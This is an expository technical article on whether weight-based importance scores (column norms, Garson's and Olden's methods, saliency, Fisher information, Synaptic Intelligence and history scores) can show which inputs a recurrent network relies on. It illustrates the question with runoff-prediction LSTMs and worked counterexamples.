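# Parameter-importance scores as explanations of which inputs a recurrent network relies on

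## Recurrent networks, importance scores and what it means to rely on an input

A recurrent neural network models data that come in order, such as daily weather records or the words of a sentence. It processes one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next, so an early input can still affect an output many steps later. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what it computes, but nobody can tell which inputs matter by looking at them. A parameter-importance score rates how much a weight matters, based on its size, its sensitivity or its history in training. Adding up the scores of all the weights that carry each input variable into the network gives a ranking of the inputs, which practitioners often present as an account of what the network relies on. Whether that account is right depends first on what "relies on"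 means.

Saadatfar, Eshghi and Behdani (2026), in *A Multi-Timestep LSTM Ensemble regressor for Enhanced Short-Term Runoff Prediction*, predicted the daily runoff of the Ajichay, a tributary of Lake Urmia in north-west Iran. Their model takes 17 inputs: temperature, snow cover and precipitation in each of four zones, two numbers that encode the month, the previous day's runoff, and the mean and standard deviation of runoff over three days. A water manager deciding which gauges to maintain would want to know which of these inputs the model uses. Saadatfar and colleagues ranked them by permutation importance, by gradients and by the network's weights, and the three rankings did not agree. Permutation importance shuffles an input's values, so the network still receives that input, but with the wrong numbers. Saadatfar and colleagues described this as removing each feature from the model in turn,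 which would require a different network.

### The networks and their weights

Let $x_t$ be the vector of $p$ input variables at step $t$, with entries $x_{t,1},\dots,x_{t,p}$, and let $h_t$ be the hidden state, with $m$ entries called units. A simple recurrent network computes

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b), \qquad \hat y = v^\top h_T + d,$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\hat y$ the prediction. $W$ is the input matrix, $U$ the recurrent matrix, and $b$ and $d$ are constants that training also sets.

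The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the type in the Ajichay study, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f), & i_t &= \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i),\\
o_t &= \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o), & g_t &= \tanh(W^g x_t + U^g h_{t-1} + b^g),\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, & h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).
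\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the cell update $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state reaches the hidden state. In *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018) stacked the four input matrices into a single matrix $W$ with $4m$ rows. Column $j$, written $W_{:j}$ and called the input column, holds every weight that carries variable $j$ into the network. Its length $\lVert W_{:j}\rVert_2$, the column norm, is the simplest weight-based measure of an input's importance.

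None of these matrices has a time index, so the network multiplies last winter's rain and yesterday's rain by the same column. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, predicted river discharge from 365 days of five weather variables with an LSTM of 10 hidden units. Each input column in such a network has 40 weights, and the five columns have five norms, which are fixed once training ends. But a single prediction has 1,825 input values. An attribution method, which scores inputs for their part in an output, gives each value its own score and computes new scores for each day's prediction.

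A stripped-down network with one unit and no tanh shows what a score on the input weight leaves out. If $h_t = w x_t + u h_{t-1}$ and $h_0 = 0$, then

$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u^{\,T-t}\, w\, x_t .$$

With $u = 0.9$, rain that fell 30 days ago counts about 4% as much as the same rain today, although $w$ is the same for both. The decay comes from the recurrent weight. In an LSTM the rate of decay varies, because the forget gate responds to the weather. Kratzert and colleagues used attributions and an empirically chosen cut-off for noise to estimate how far back the inputs influenced the prediction in a snow-fed basin. Although the weights were the same all year, the estimate was fewer than 10 to 20 days in summer and 140 to 150 days around the hundredth day of the year, near the start of the snowmelt.

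### Dependence, reliance and necessity

Let $F(x)$ be the trained network's prediction from a whole sequence $x$, where $x_{:j}$ is the complete series of variable $j$ and $x_{:-j}$ is the series of all the other variables. Saying that the network "uses" variable $j$ can mean at least three things.

The network *depends* on variable $j$ if some change to $x_{:j}$, with everything else held fixed, changes $F(x)$. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines the absence of dependence as the case where the supremum of the change in output that variable $j$ alone can produce, taken over the whole input space, is zero. Tank and colleagues likewise define it for time series as invariance of the prediction function, and point out that a column of zeros in the input weight matrix guarantees it. The definition uses no data, so a network that responds to snow cover only on days above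 50 °C depends on snow cover, even though the record will contain no such day.

*Reliance* brings in the data and the error. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, hold the model fixed and replace the variable with values from an independent example, so that it says nothing about the outcome but keeps its usual distribution. Their measure is the ratio of the error after the switch to the error before it: 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the error. Taking the difference instead of the ratio gives permutation importance,

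$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\,L\big(y, F(\tilde x_{:j}, x_{:-j})\big) - \mathbb{E}\,L\big(y, F(x)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\tilde x_{:j}$ the series taken from another example.

A variable has *necessity* if the error rises when the network has to learn without it:

$$N_j = \mathbb{E}\,L\big(y, F_{-j}(x_{:-j})\big) - \mathbb{E}\,L\big(y, F(x)\big),$$

with $F_{-j}$ a network trained from scratch on the remaining variables. Statisticians know this as leave-one-covariate-out; *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the version computed on a test set, and *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package of that name, specifies that both models must come from the same learning method. Fisher and colleagues object to reading $N_j$ as a fact about the original network. Two models enter the formula, so it cannot measure how much either of them relies on the variable, and they call the quantity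 "algorithm reliance" because the fitting procedure is all that the two have in common. With neural networks there is a practical snag as well. Results from dropping inputs and refitting may change with the initial training conditions, as Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, warn, so a single retrained network is thin evidence.

Some implications do hold between the three. Reliance implies dependence, since an output that never changes cannot produce a different error. And for a network with the lowest attainable error, necessity implies reliance. To see this, note that shuffling variable $j$ amounts to running the network with $x_{:j}$ frozen at a series drawn at random. Each frozen version is a model that ignores the true value of variable $j$. If retraining could have found that model too, its error cannot fall below $R_{-j}$, the best error attainable without the variable.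 Averaging over the draws gives

$$\mathrm{PI}_j \;\ge\; R_{-j} - \mathbb{E}\,L\big(y, F(x)\big),$$

and when $F$ itself attains the lowest error $R$, the right-hand side is $R_{-j} - R$, the necessity of variable $j$ under ideal training. Nothing guarantees the converse.

### Duplicated inputs

Suppose two rain gauges, A and B, always give the same reading, with variance 1, and the target equals that reading. The prediction $\alpha x_A + (1-\alpha) x_B$ is perfect for every $\alpha$. Shuffling A raises the mean squared error by $2\alpha^2$, shuffling B raises it by $2(1-\alpha)^2$, and retraining with only one of the gauges leaves it at zero.

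| Prediction | Rise in error, A shuffled | Rise in error, B shuffled | Rise in error, retrained without A (or without B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_A$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12 x_A + \tfrac12 x_B$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $2x_A - x_B$ | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The three models make the same predictions on every day that will ever occur. The model in the top row relies entirely on gauge A, but neither gauge is necessary to any of the models. Withholding both gauges raises the error by 1. Shuffling A alone raises the top-row model's error by more, because the model then bases its predictions on wrong readings rather than making them without readings.

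If two inputs to an LSTM are identical, together they contribute $(W_{:A} + W_{:B})\,x_{t,A}$ to each gate and to the cell update. Here too, the training data constrain only the sum of the two columns, so any split of that sum fits equally well. The column norms depend on the split, as do the permutation importances.

Inputs that nearly duplicate one another are more common than exact copies. *Stream-Flow Forecasting of Small Rivers Based on LSTM* (2020) retrained its network on different sets of inputs and found that it needed both past flow and rainfall, but that the kinds of rainfall data made little difference, so the separate rain series could largely replace one another. Permutation importance does not reveal this kind of redundancy. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that when a model uses two correlated inputs, each can keep a sizeable score even as their correlation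 approaches 1.

People disagree about whether that is a fault. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* adopts the axiom that importance should collapse once an input becomes redundant. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) instead requires, for scores meant to explain data, that adding a copy of an input leave the original's importance unchanged. In its test case, $y = x_1 + x_2$ and a third input $x_3$ equals $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_1$ should still rank equally with $x_2$. If the noise has variance 0.01, retraining without $x_1$ raises the squared error by only about 0.01, while retraining without $x_2$ raises it by 1. A necessity score therefore fails this test, and rightly, because it measures whether an input is needed.

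Near-copies also make shuffling itself suspect. In the Ajichay data, snow cover in the second zone ranges from 0 to 99% and temperature from about −18 to 28 °C, so shuffling one without the other can put full snow cover on the hottest day. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated a linear relationship with ten inputs, five of which had the same true coefficient, and correlated two of those five at 0.9. Small neural networks trained on 2,000 examples gave the correlated pair higher permutation importance than the other three, and often higher than an input with a larger coefficient. Linear models kept the correct order. Hooker and Mentch attribute the networks' errors to extrapolation, because the shuffled examples lie where the network had no training data and its output is close to arbitrary. The score accurately measures how the fixed network behaves on shuffled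 data, but not how it responds to weather that occurs.

One remedy is to shuffle conditionally, drawing new values of a variable that remain plausible given the others. For the two gauges, the new values are identical to the old ones because B determines A exactly. Every score in the table therefore drops to zero, including A's score in the model that uses only A. Conditional shuffling thus measures less whether a model relies on a variable and more whether the variable is necessary.

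### Association in the data

A hydrologist may want to know only whether snow cover carries information about runoff, regardless of how the network uses it. This is a question about association in the data. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish two forms of this question, whether an input is informative about the target on its own and whether it is informative once the other inputs are known. Neither implies the other. If the target is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, each flip alone is uninformative, but the two together determine the target and both are necessary. Gauge A is perfectly associated with the target on its own, but has no association with it once B is known.

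A model can rely on an input that carries no information about the target, even in combination with other inputs. Ewald and colleagues construct a case with a target $y$ independent of $x_1$, a copy $x_2 = x_1$, and the model $x_1 - x_2$. On real data this model always outputs zero. Shuffling $x_1$ stops the copies from cancelling, which raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3. The model depends on $x_1$ and relies on it by the permutation measure. Conversely, a network that uses only gauge B does not rely on gauge A, however strongly A correlates with the flow.

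Raskutti and colleagues add causal relevance, meaning that intervening on the input would change the target. They conclude that analysts should not swap importance methods for one another, or benchmark one against another, unless both measure the same kind of relevance. That rule is sensible for weight-based rankings too, because a low correlation between column norms and permutation importances may mean that one of them is wrong, or only that they measure different things.

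### The attribution methods

Attribution methods start from the network's output, and most score each input value $x_{t,j}$ separately. The *gradient* is the derivative $\partial F/\partial x_{t,j}$, the rate at which the output changes as that value changes. To rank variables, Saadatfar and colleagues averaged the gradient's absolute value over test examples. In *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018), Horel, Mison and colleagues squared the derivatives before averaging so that positive and negative ones would not cancel, and computed a separate importance for each time lag. Gradients depend on the inputs' units, so analysts normalise the inputs first. For example, measuring rain in metres instead of millimetres multiplies its gradient by 1,000.

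*Gradient times input* is $x_{t,j}\,\partial F/\partial x_{t,j}$. Summed over all inputs, it approximates the change in output from an all-zero sequence to $x$, and the approximation is exact if $F$ is linear. *Integrated gradients* replaces the derivative at $x$ with its average along the straight line from a chosen baseline $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,j} = (x_{t,j} - x'_{t,j}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,j}}\, da .$$

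These scores add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$. Kratzert and colleagues approximated the integral with 1,000 steps and used a sequence of zeros as the baseline. They had standardised their inputs, so zero meant average weather. The Ajichay study scales each input to the range from 0 to 1, so the same baseline there would mean each input's lowest value on record.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* begins with the output value and distributes it backwards through the network. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ik}$ to the sum that enters unit $k$, it receives the matching share of that unit's relevance:

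$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k}}\, R_k .$$

Where an LSTM multiplies a gate by a signal, the usual convention gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

*Shapley-based scores* come from cooperative game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are available. The score of input $j$ is the average of what it adds to $v$, over all the orders in which the $p$ inputs could arrive:

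$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Horel and colleagues note that the amount of computation becomes prohibitive in high dimensions. Five weather variables have 32 subsets, but 1,825 separate daily values have $2^{1825}$, so in practice analysts sample subsets or score whole series. Unlike the other methods, *permutation importance* ($\mathrm{PI}_j$ above) requires the true targets, because it measures error rather than output.

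### What parameter scores were for

Engineers devised most single-weight scores for purposes other than explaining which inputs a network relies on. Pruning makes a network smaller by deleting weights, and a pruning score estimates which deletions will do the least harm. Continual learning trains one network on several tasks in succession, but learning a new task tends to overwrite what the network learned before. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) introduced a running measure of each weight's importance to past tasks and a penalty on later changes to the important weights. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) applied this and other weight-importance methods to recurrent networks. Such a score succeeds if the pruned or retrained network stays accurate, so its sum over an input column need not be meaningful.

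Two older weight-based methods, Garson's (1991) and Olden's (2004), were designed to measure variable importance. As Pizarroso and colleagues describe them, both multiply the weights along each path from an input through the hidden layer to the output and add up the products. Garson's method uses absolute values, while Olden's keeps the signs. Pizarroso and colleagues object that both methods use only the connection weights, whereas derivatives also reflect the activation functions and the input values. Both methods also follow paths through a feed-forward network, and neither formula has a term for recurrent weights.

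## How weights are scored and summed into rankings

Ranking inputs by their weights requires a score for each weight and a rule for combining the scores in each input column. Some scores use only the trained weights, some also need data and derivatives, and others need a record of the training run. Below, $\theta_k$ is a single weight and $g_k = \partial L/\partial \theta_k$ is the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to it.

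### Scores from the size of the weights

In an LSTM the column norm of input $j$ runs over the three gates and the cell update:

$$\lVert W_{:j}\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[(W^f_{kj})^2 + (W^i_{kj})^2 + (W^o_{kj})^2 + (W^g_{kj})^2\Big]} .$$

The calculation needs no data and costs almost nothing.

A large weight norm does not show that a network needs a feature. Two identical rain gauges, for example, can both have large weights even though the network needs only one of them. Some papers still treat the norm as evidence of necessity. *A mask-based peak-to-average power ratio reduction scheme for affine frequency division multiplexing*, which concerns a small network for processing radio signals, reports that the first-layer weights of certain features keep a norm above 4.0 and concludes that every feature is indispensable.

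The column norm stops at the hidden layer, whereas Garson's and Olden's methods follow each connection on to the output. Take a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, where $w_{kj}$ is the weight from input $j$ to hidden unit $k$ and $v_k$ the weight from that unit to the output. Then

$$G_j = \frac{\sum_k |v_k w_{kj}|}{\sum_{j'}\sum_k |v_k w_{kj'}|}, \qquad O_j = \sum_k v_k w_{kj},$$

where $G_j$ is Garson's score and $O_j$ is Olden's, also called the connection-weight score. Some versions of Garson's method first turn the products into shares within each hidden unit. The output weight then cancels, because $|v_k w_{kj}| / \sum_{j'} |v_k w_{kj'}| = |w_{kj}| / \sum_{j'} |w_{kj'}|$, and a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as any other.

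Both methods are available in the R package NeuralNetTools. According to NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, its version of Garson's method accepts only networks with one hidden layer and one output, and it discards any direct connections from inputs to output, which can make the result misleading. Olden's method extends to several hidden layers, and the package adds direct connections to the sum, although the original method did not cover them. Garson's shares always add up to 1, but Olden's scores have no fixed scale, so NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights* advises against comparing them between models. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, preferred connection weights based on simulations, and the method is still used, for example in *A Precise Apple Quality Prediction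 Model Integrating Driving Factor Screening*.

### A two-input example

Suppose a network has two hidden units. Input $x_1$ connects to them with weights $(2, 2)$ and input $x_2$ with weights $(0.5, -0.5)$, and the hidden units connect to the output with weights $(1, -1)$. The products along the paths are 2 and −2 for $x_1$, and 0.5 and 0.5 for $x_2$. Garson's method adds their absolute values, 4 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, and gives $x_1$ 80% of the importance and $x_2$ 20%. Olden's method keeps the signs and gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1. The column norms are 2.83 for $x_1$ and 0.71 for $x_2$, the same four-to-one ratio as in Garson's method.

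If the hidden units are linear, the output is

$$(2x_1 + 0.5x_2) - (2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = x_2 .$$

The network ignores $x_1$ completely, so Olden's scores are exactly right and the other two put the wrong input first.

With tanh units the answer changes. The identity $\tanh a - \tanh b = \sinh(a-b)/(\cosh a \cosh b)$ gives

$$\tanh(2x_1 + 0.5x_2) - \tanh(2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = \frac{2\sinh x_2}{\cosh 4x_1 + \cosh x_2}.$$

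Now $x_1$ controls how strongly $x_2$ affects the output. With $x_2 = 1$, the output is 0.92 when $x_1 = 0$ but only 0.08 when $x_1 = 1$. The network depends on $x_1$, so Olden's score of zero is wrong too. How much $x_1$ matters depends on the data as well as the weights. If both inputs stay between −0.1 and 0.1, the tanh units are almost linear and $x_1$ can change the output by at most about 4%.

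In a recurrent network, an input's effect on the output also depends on how long ago it arrived, even when the units are linear. Suppose the first hidden unit carries over 90% of its value from one step to the next, and the second 50%. An input from $\tau$ steps ago reaches the output with strength $v^\top U^\tau W_{:j}$, which is $2(0.9^\tau - 0.5^\tau)$ for $x_1$ and $0.5(0.9^\tau + 0.5^\tau)$ for $x_2$. At the current step these are 0 and 1, as before. One step back they are 0.8 and 0.7, and two steps back 1.12 and 0.53. The cancellation holds only for the latest input, so a recurrent version of Olden's method would need a separate score for every lag.

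### Scores from sensitivity

Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, estimates how much the loss would rise if someone deleted a weight. For small changes $\delta_k$ to the weights,

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_k g_k \delta_k + \tfrac12 \sum_k H_{kk}\delta_k^2 + \tfrac12 \sum_{k \neq l} H_{kl}\,\delta_k \delta_l ,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At the end of training the first sum is close to zero. The method drops the last sum to save computation, and deleting a weight means $\delta_k = -\theta_k$. That leaves the saliency

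$$s_k = \tfrac12 H_{kk}\,\theta_k^2 ,$$

which is small for a large weight if the loss is flat in its direction. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* notes that even the diagonal of the Hessian costs more than ordinary backpropagation, and that the curvature it measures can be negative.

The dropped terms matter when saliencies are summed. In the example of the identical rain gauges, with half the squared error as the loss, every entry of $H$ is 1. For the prediction $\tfrac12 x_A + \tfrac12 x_B$, each weight has a saliency of 0.125, so the sum is 0.25, but deleting both weights raises the loss by 0.5. For $2x_A - x_B$, the saliencies are 2 and 0.5, so the sum is 2.5, but deleting both weights raises the loss by only 0.5. The saliencies in an input column can likewise add up to more or less than the increase in loss from deleting the column.

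Keeping only the first-order term gives *weight times gradient*, $-\theta_k g_k$, which one backward pass computes for all the weights. In a fully trained network, however, $g_k$ averages to zero over the training examples, so every weight's average score is also zero. Taking the absolute value or square of each example's score before averaging avoids this, but the result then measures how much the losses on individual examples would change in either direction, which may be far more than the overall loss would rise.

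It is also possible to differentiate the output instead of the loss. *Machine learning to predict microbial community functions* scores input $j$ of a feed-forward network by the average derivative over its $J$ first-layer weights, with signs kept:

$$f_j = \frac1J \sum_{k=1}^{J} \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_{kj}} .$$

In the two-input example with linear units, $\partial F/\partial w_{kj} = v_k x_j$. The output weights 1 and −1 cancel in the average, so both inputs score zero, even though the output equals $x_2$.

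### The Fisher score and its estimates

The Fisher score leaves out the weight's own size and measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to a change in the weight:

$$\mathcal{I}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_k} \right)^{2} \right].$$

The outer average is over the inputs in the data. The inner average is over outputs drawn from the network's predictions, so the definition does not use the observed targets.

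For a network that predicts runoff with normally distributed errors of fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the inner average works out exactly:

$$\mathcal{I}_k = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Computing these scores takes one backward pass per example. In a recurrent network, the same weight acts at every time step, so its derivative is a sum over all steps. The sum is taken before squaring, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

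Many programs put the observed target in place of the sampled one, which gives the *empirical Fisher*. For the runoff network it is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\big(y - F(x)\big)^2 \left(\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Each day now counts in proportion to its squared error, so a few badly predicted floods can determine the ranking. If a network fits its training data perfectly, every weight scores zero, however much the network uses it.

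A classifier has no such closed form, and the exact score requires a separate gradient for every class and every example. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five ways of computing the score within elastic weight consolidation, a continual-learning method that penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its Fisher score. The networks learned five image-classification tasks in succession, each with two classes. The table gives the mean final accuracy over all tasks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and its standard error over 30 runs, using the best penalty strength for each estimator.

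| Estimate | Gradients it uses | Accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Squared for every class, weighted by predicted probability | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact on 500 examples | The same, on a random subset of the data | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| Sampled | Squared for one class drawn from the predictions | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | Squared for the correct class | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
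| Batched | Summed over 128 examples for the correct classes, then squared | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | None | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

van de Ven concludes that the exact score works substantially better and that, when computing time is short, it is better to use fewer examples than a cruder formula. The advantage over the empirical Fisher is 1.6 points, which is suggestive but not overwhelming next to those standard errors. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the best accuracies all lay between 98.9% and 99.1%. The estimates differed much more in scale. On the digits the batched version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so Fisher scores computed by different programs are not comparable in size.

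The batched version is probably the most common, because two popular continual-learning libraries use it. It sums the gradients in a batch before squaring, so opposite gradients cancel. Two examples with gradients 1 and −1 each add 1 to the empirical Fisher, but a batch of those two adds nothing to the batched score. If the average gradient is close to zero, the batched score is still proportional to the empirical one in expectation, though noisier. This may be why the two scores protected old tasks about equally well. The experiment measured forgetting in image classifiers, so it does not show which score best ranks the inputs of a recurrent network.

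MohammadZadeh Eivaghi and Aliyari Shoorehdeli (2024), in *Dynamic Importance Learning using Fisher Information Matrix (FIM) for Nonlinear Dynamic Mapping*, proposed using Fisher information to rank the inputs to models of dynamic systems, such as acidity control in a chemical tank. Their non-recurrent networks take the last $\tau$ values of a control signal and of the system's output as $2\tau$ separate inputs, so each lagged value has its own weight column. A factor $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1 multiplies column $j$ and serves as its importance score.

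With $h$ hidden units, the full Fisher matrix of the first layer has $2h\tau$ rows, and the cost of inverting it grows as $(h\tau)^3$. MohammadZadeh Eivaghi and Aliyari Shoorehdeli replace it with the covariance matrix $C$ of the inputs, which takes on the order of $\tau^2$ operations, and train a logistic regression to turn $C$ into the factors. This is a drastic substitution, because the covariance of the inputs is the same whatever the network has learned. MohammadZadeh Eivaghi and Aliyari Shoorehdeli acknowledge that it loses information about the model's predictive power. To compensate, they add a penalty to the training loss,

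$$\lambda\,\big(\operatorname{var}[y] - q^\top \operatorname{diag}(\alpha)\, C \operatorname{diag}(\alpha)\, q\big)^2 ,$$

where $q$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the inputs. The penalty pushes the factors towards values that account for the variance of the output.

The paper states that weights with large diagonal entries in the Fisher matrix have imprecise estimates. But its own formula makes the variance of the estimates the inverse of that matrix, so large entries should indicate precise estimates. The factors take part in training, so they describe a network trained with them and cannot rank the inputs of an existing network without further training.

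### Scores from the training history

Synaptic Intelligence credits each weight with the fall in loss that its own movement produced. If $\theta_k(s)$ is the weight at training step $s$ and $g_k(s)$ its gradient there, then

$$\omega_k = -\sum_s g_k(s)\,\big[\theta_k(s+1) - \theta_k(s)\big].$$

With very small steps and gradients computed on all the data, the $\omega_k$ of all the weights add up to the total fall in loss. With gradients from random batches, the usual practice, noise typically makes $\omega_k$ too large. The method then divides by the square of the distance the weight travelled from start to finish, $\Delta_k$:

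$$\Omega_k = \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \xi} .$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. Training already computes the gradients, so scoring requires only some extra memory and arithmetic for each weight.

The division can reverse a ranking. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 \sum_k H_k(\theta_k - \theta_k^*)^2$ and training brings every weight to its best value $\theta_k^*$. Then $\omega_k = \tfrac12 H_k \Delta_k^2$, and with $\xi = 0$ the final score is $\Omega_k = \tfrac12 H_k$. A weight with curvature 1 that moves a distance of 3 has $\omega = 4.5$ and $\Omega = 0.5$. A weight with curvature 4 that moves a distance of 1 has $\omega = 2$ and $\Omega = 2$. The first weight did more to lower the loss during training, but the finished network is more sensitive to the second. For losses that are not quadratic, *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* predicts no simple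 relation between $\Omega_k$ and the final curvature, but reports that the two were correlated in practice.

The constant $\xi$ also makes a weight look unimportant if its random starting value happens to be nearly right. If the weight with curvature 4 starts only 0.01 from its best value, $\Omega$ falls from 2 to about 0.18 with $\xi = 0.001$ and to about 0.002 with $\xi = 0.1$. The original experiments used both settings.

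When a weight moves in a direction that raises the loss, its $\omega_k$ is negative. In continual learning, a negative score would reward later changes to the weight, so programmers often clamp negative scores to zero, a step that the original paper does not mention. The clamped scores no longer sum to the drop in loss. For example, if two weights have $\omega$ values of 3 and −1, the loss fell by 2, but the clamped scores add up to 3.

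One of the original experiments suggests that first-layer scores follow the inputs. The network learned to recognise digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels in a different random order. The first-layer $\omega_k$ were uncorrelated between tasks, as expected if they track which pixels carry information. Synaptic Intelligence and Fisher scores are still used for their original purpose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried both as penalties while fine-tuning a language model on 100 tasks in succession in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026).

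de Sá (2019), in *Variance-based Feature Importance in Neural Networks*, designed a history score specifically to rank inputs. It assumes that the weights of an important input change more during training. Welford's algorithm, a way of computing a variance without storing past values, updates a running mean $\mu_n$ and a running sum of squares $M_n$ for each input weight at the end of each epoch, or pass through the data:

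$$\mu_n = \mu_{n-1} + \frac{w_n - \mu_{n-1}}{n}, \qquad M_n = M_{n-1} + (w_n - \mu_{n-1})(w_n - \mu_n).$$

After $N$ epochs the variance of each weight is $s^2 = M_N/(N-1)$, and the score of input $j$ is

$$V_j = \sum_k s_{kj}^2\,|w_{kj}| ,$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the final weight. Multiplying by the final weight keeps a weight that merely shrank to zero from counting.

De Sá's code calculates the variance of each weight using its values from the end of the first epoch onward. A weight that reaches 3 during that epoch and stays there has zero variance and adds nothing to its input's score, so inputs the network learns to use quickly can rank low. The code also rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, so the lowest-ranked input scores zero even if the network relies heavily on it. The method uses the first weight array of the first layer. For an LSTM in Keras, the software library de Sá used,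 that array holds the input weights for all the gates and the cell update but no recurrent weights.

A third history method, from *Importance estimate of features via analysis of their weight and gradient profile* (2024), puts an extra layer in front of the network. This layer multiplies each input by its own factor $p_j$, which starts at 1. The layer can also go in front of a partly or fully trained network. *Explainability and importance estimate of time series classifier via embedded neural network* (Chan, Šimić and Veas, 2025) describes two ways of using the layer and adapts them to time series.

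In the *weight profile*, training adjusts a factor $p_j$ for each input $j$, and the final $|p_j|$ ranks the inputs. Chan and colleagues treat the unrestricted version mainly as a baseline. Doubling $p_j$ and halving the weights in column $j$ leaves every prediction the same, so the predictions do not determine $p_j$.

In the *gradient profile*, the factors stay fixed at 1 and the program records the loss gradient with respect to each of them for every batch. One score, Grad-AUC, sums the gradients within each epoch and takes the absolute area under the resulting curve. Grad-ROC does the same with the differences between epochs. Grad-STD uses the standard deviation across the batches of each epoch instead of the sum. Multiplying an input by $p_j$ has the same effect as multiplying its whole column by $p_j$, so at $p_j = 1$

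$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_j} = \sum_k W_{kj}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{kj}} .$$

The gradient profile is the signed sum of weight times gradient over an input's column, tracked through training. In a network that has converged, the summed gradients should stay close to zero, and only their spread across batches would provide much information about the inputs.

For a series with several variables, the layer can have one factor per variable (one per input column) or one per variable at each time step. The second version shows which steps matter, but it requires fixed-length windows and an extra rule for combining the factors across steps.

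### Choices in adding up the scores

The choice between keeping signs, taking absolute values and squaring the scores depends partly on whether scores of opposite sign should cancel. It also determines how much a single large weight counts. Suppose one input has weights $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ and another has weights $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. The absolute values sum to 2 and 4, so the second input ranks higher. The squares sum to 4 for both, so the column norms tie. Ranking by the largest single weight would place the first input higher.

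Sums and means give the same ranking of single inputs, because every input column has $4m$ weights, but they can rank groups of different sizes differently. The Ajichay model receives precipitation from four zones but only one value for the previous day's runoff. If each precipitation column scored 2 and the runoff column 5, precipitation would rank above runoff by sum (8 to 5) but below it by mean (2 to 5). Size also affects comparisons between matrices. An LSTM with 5 inputs and 10 units has 200 input weights and 400 recurrent weights, so if all the weights had the same score, the recurrent total would be twice as large.

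Pooling the gates hides what an input does. The squared column norm is the sum of the squared norms for the three gates and the cell update, so an input can have a large norm because it controls how long the network remembers, even if it adds little to the cell state. Pooling also ignores the different slopes of the activation functions. The function $\sigma$ in the gates has a slope of at most 1/4, while the tanh in the cell update has a slope of up to 1. The same weight can therefore move the cell update up to four times as much as a gate, before counting any effects later in the network. Ranking inputs separately for each gate and the cell update avoids this mixing, but it produces four rankings when one is usually needed.

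Normalising scores within each layer can change the order of units in a network with several recurrent layers, but not the order of the inputs, because their weights all belong to the same layer. Suppose two units in the first layer score 6 and 2, and two in the second score 0.6 each. Without normalisation, both first-layer units rank above the second-layer units. Dividing each score by its layer's total gives 0.75 and 0.25 in the first layer and 0.5 for each unit in the second, so the unit that scored 2 drops to last place.

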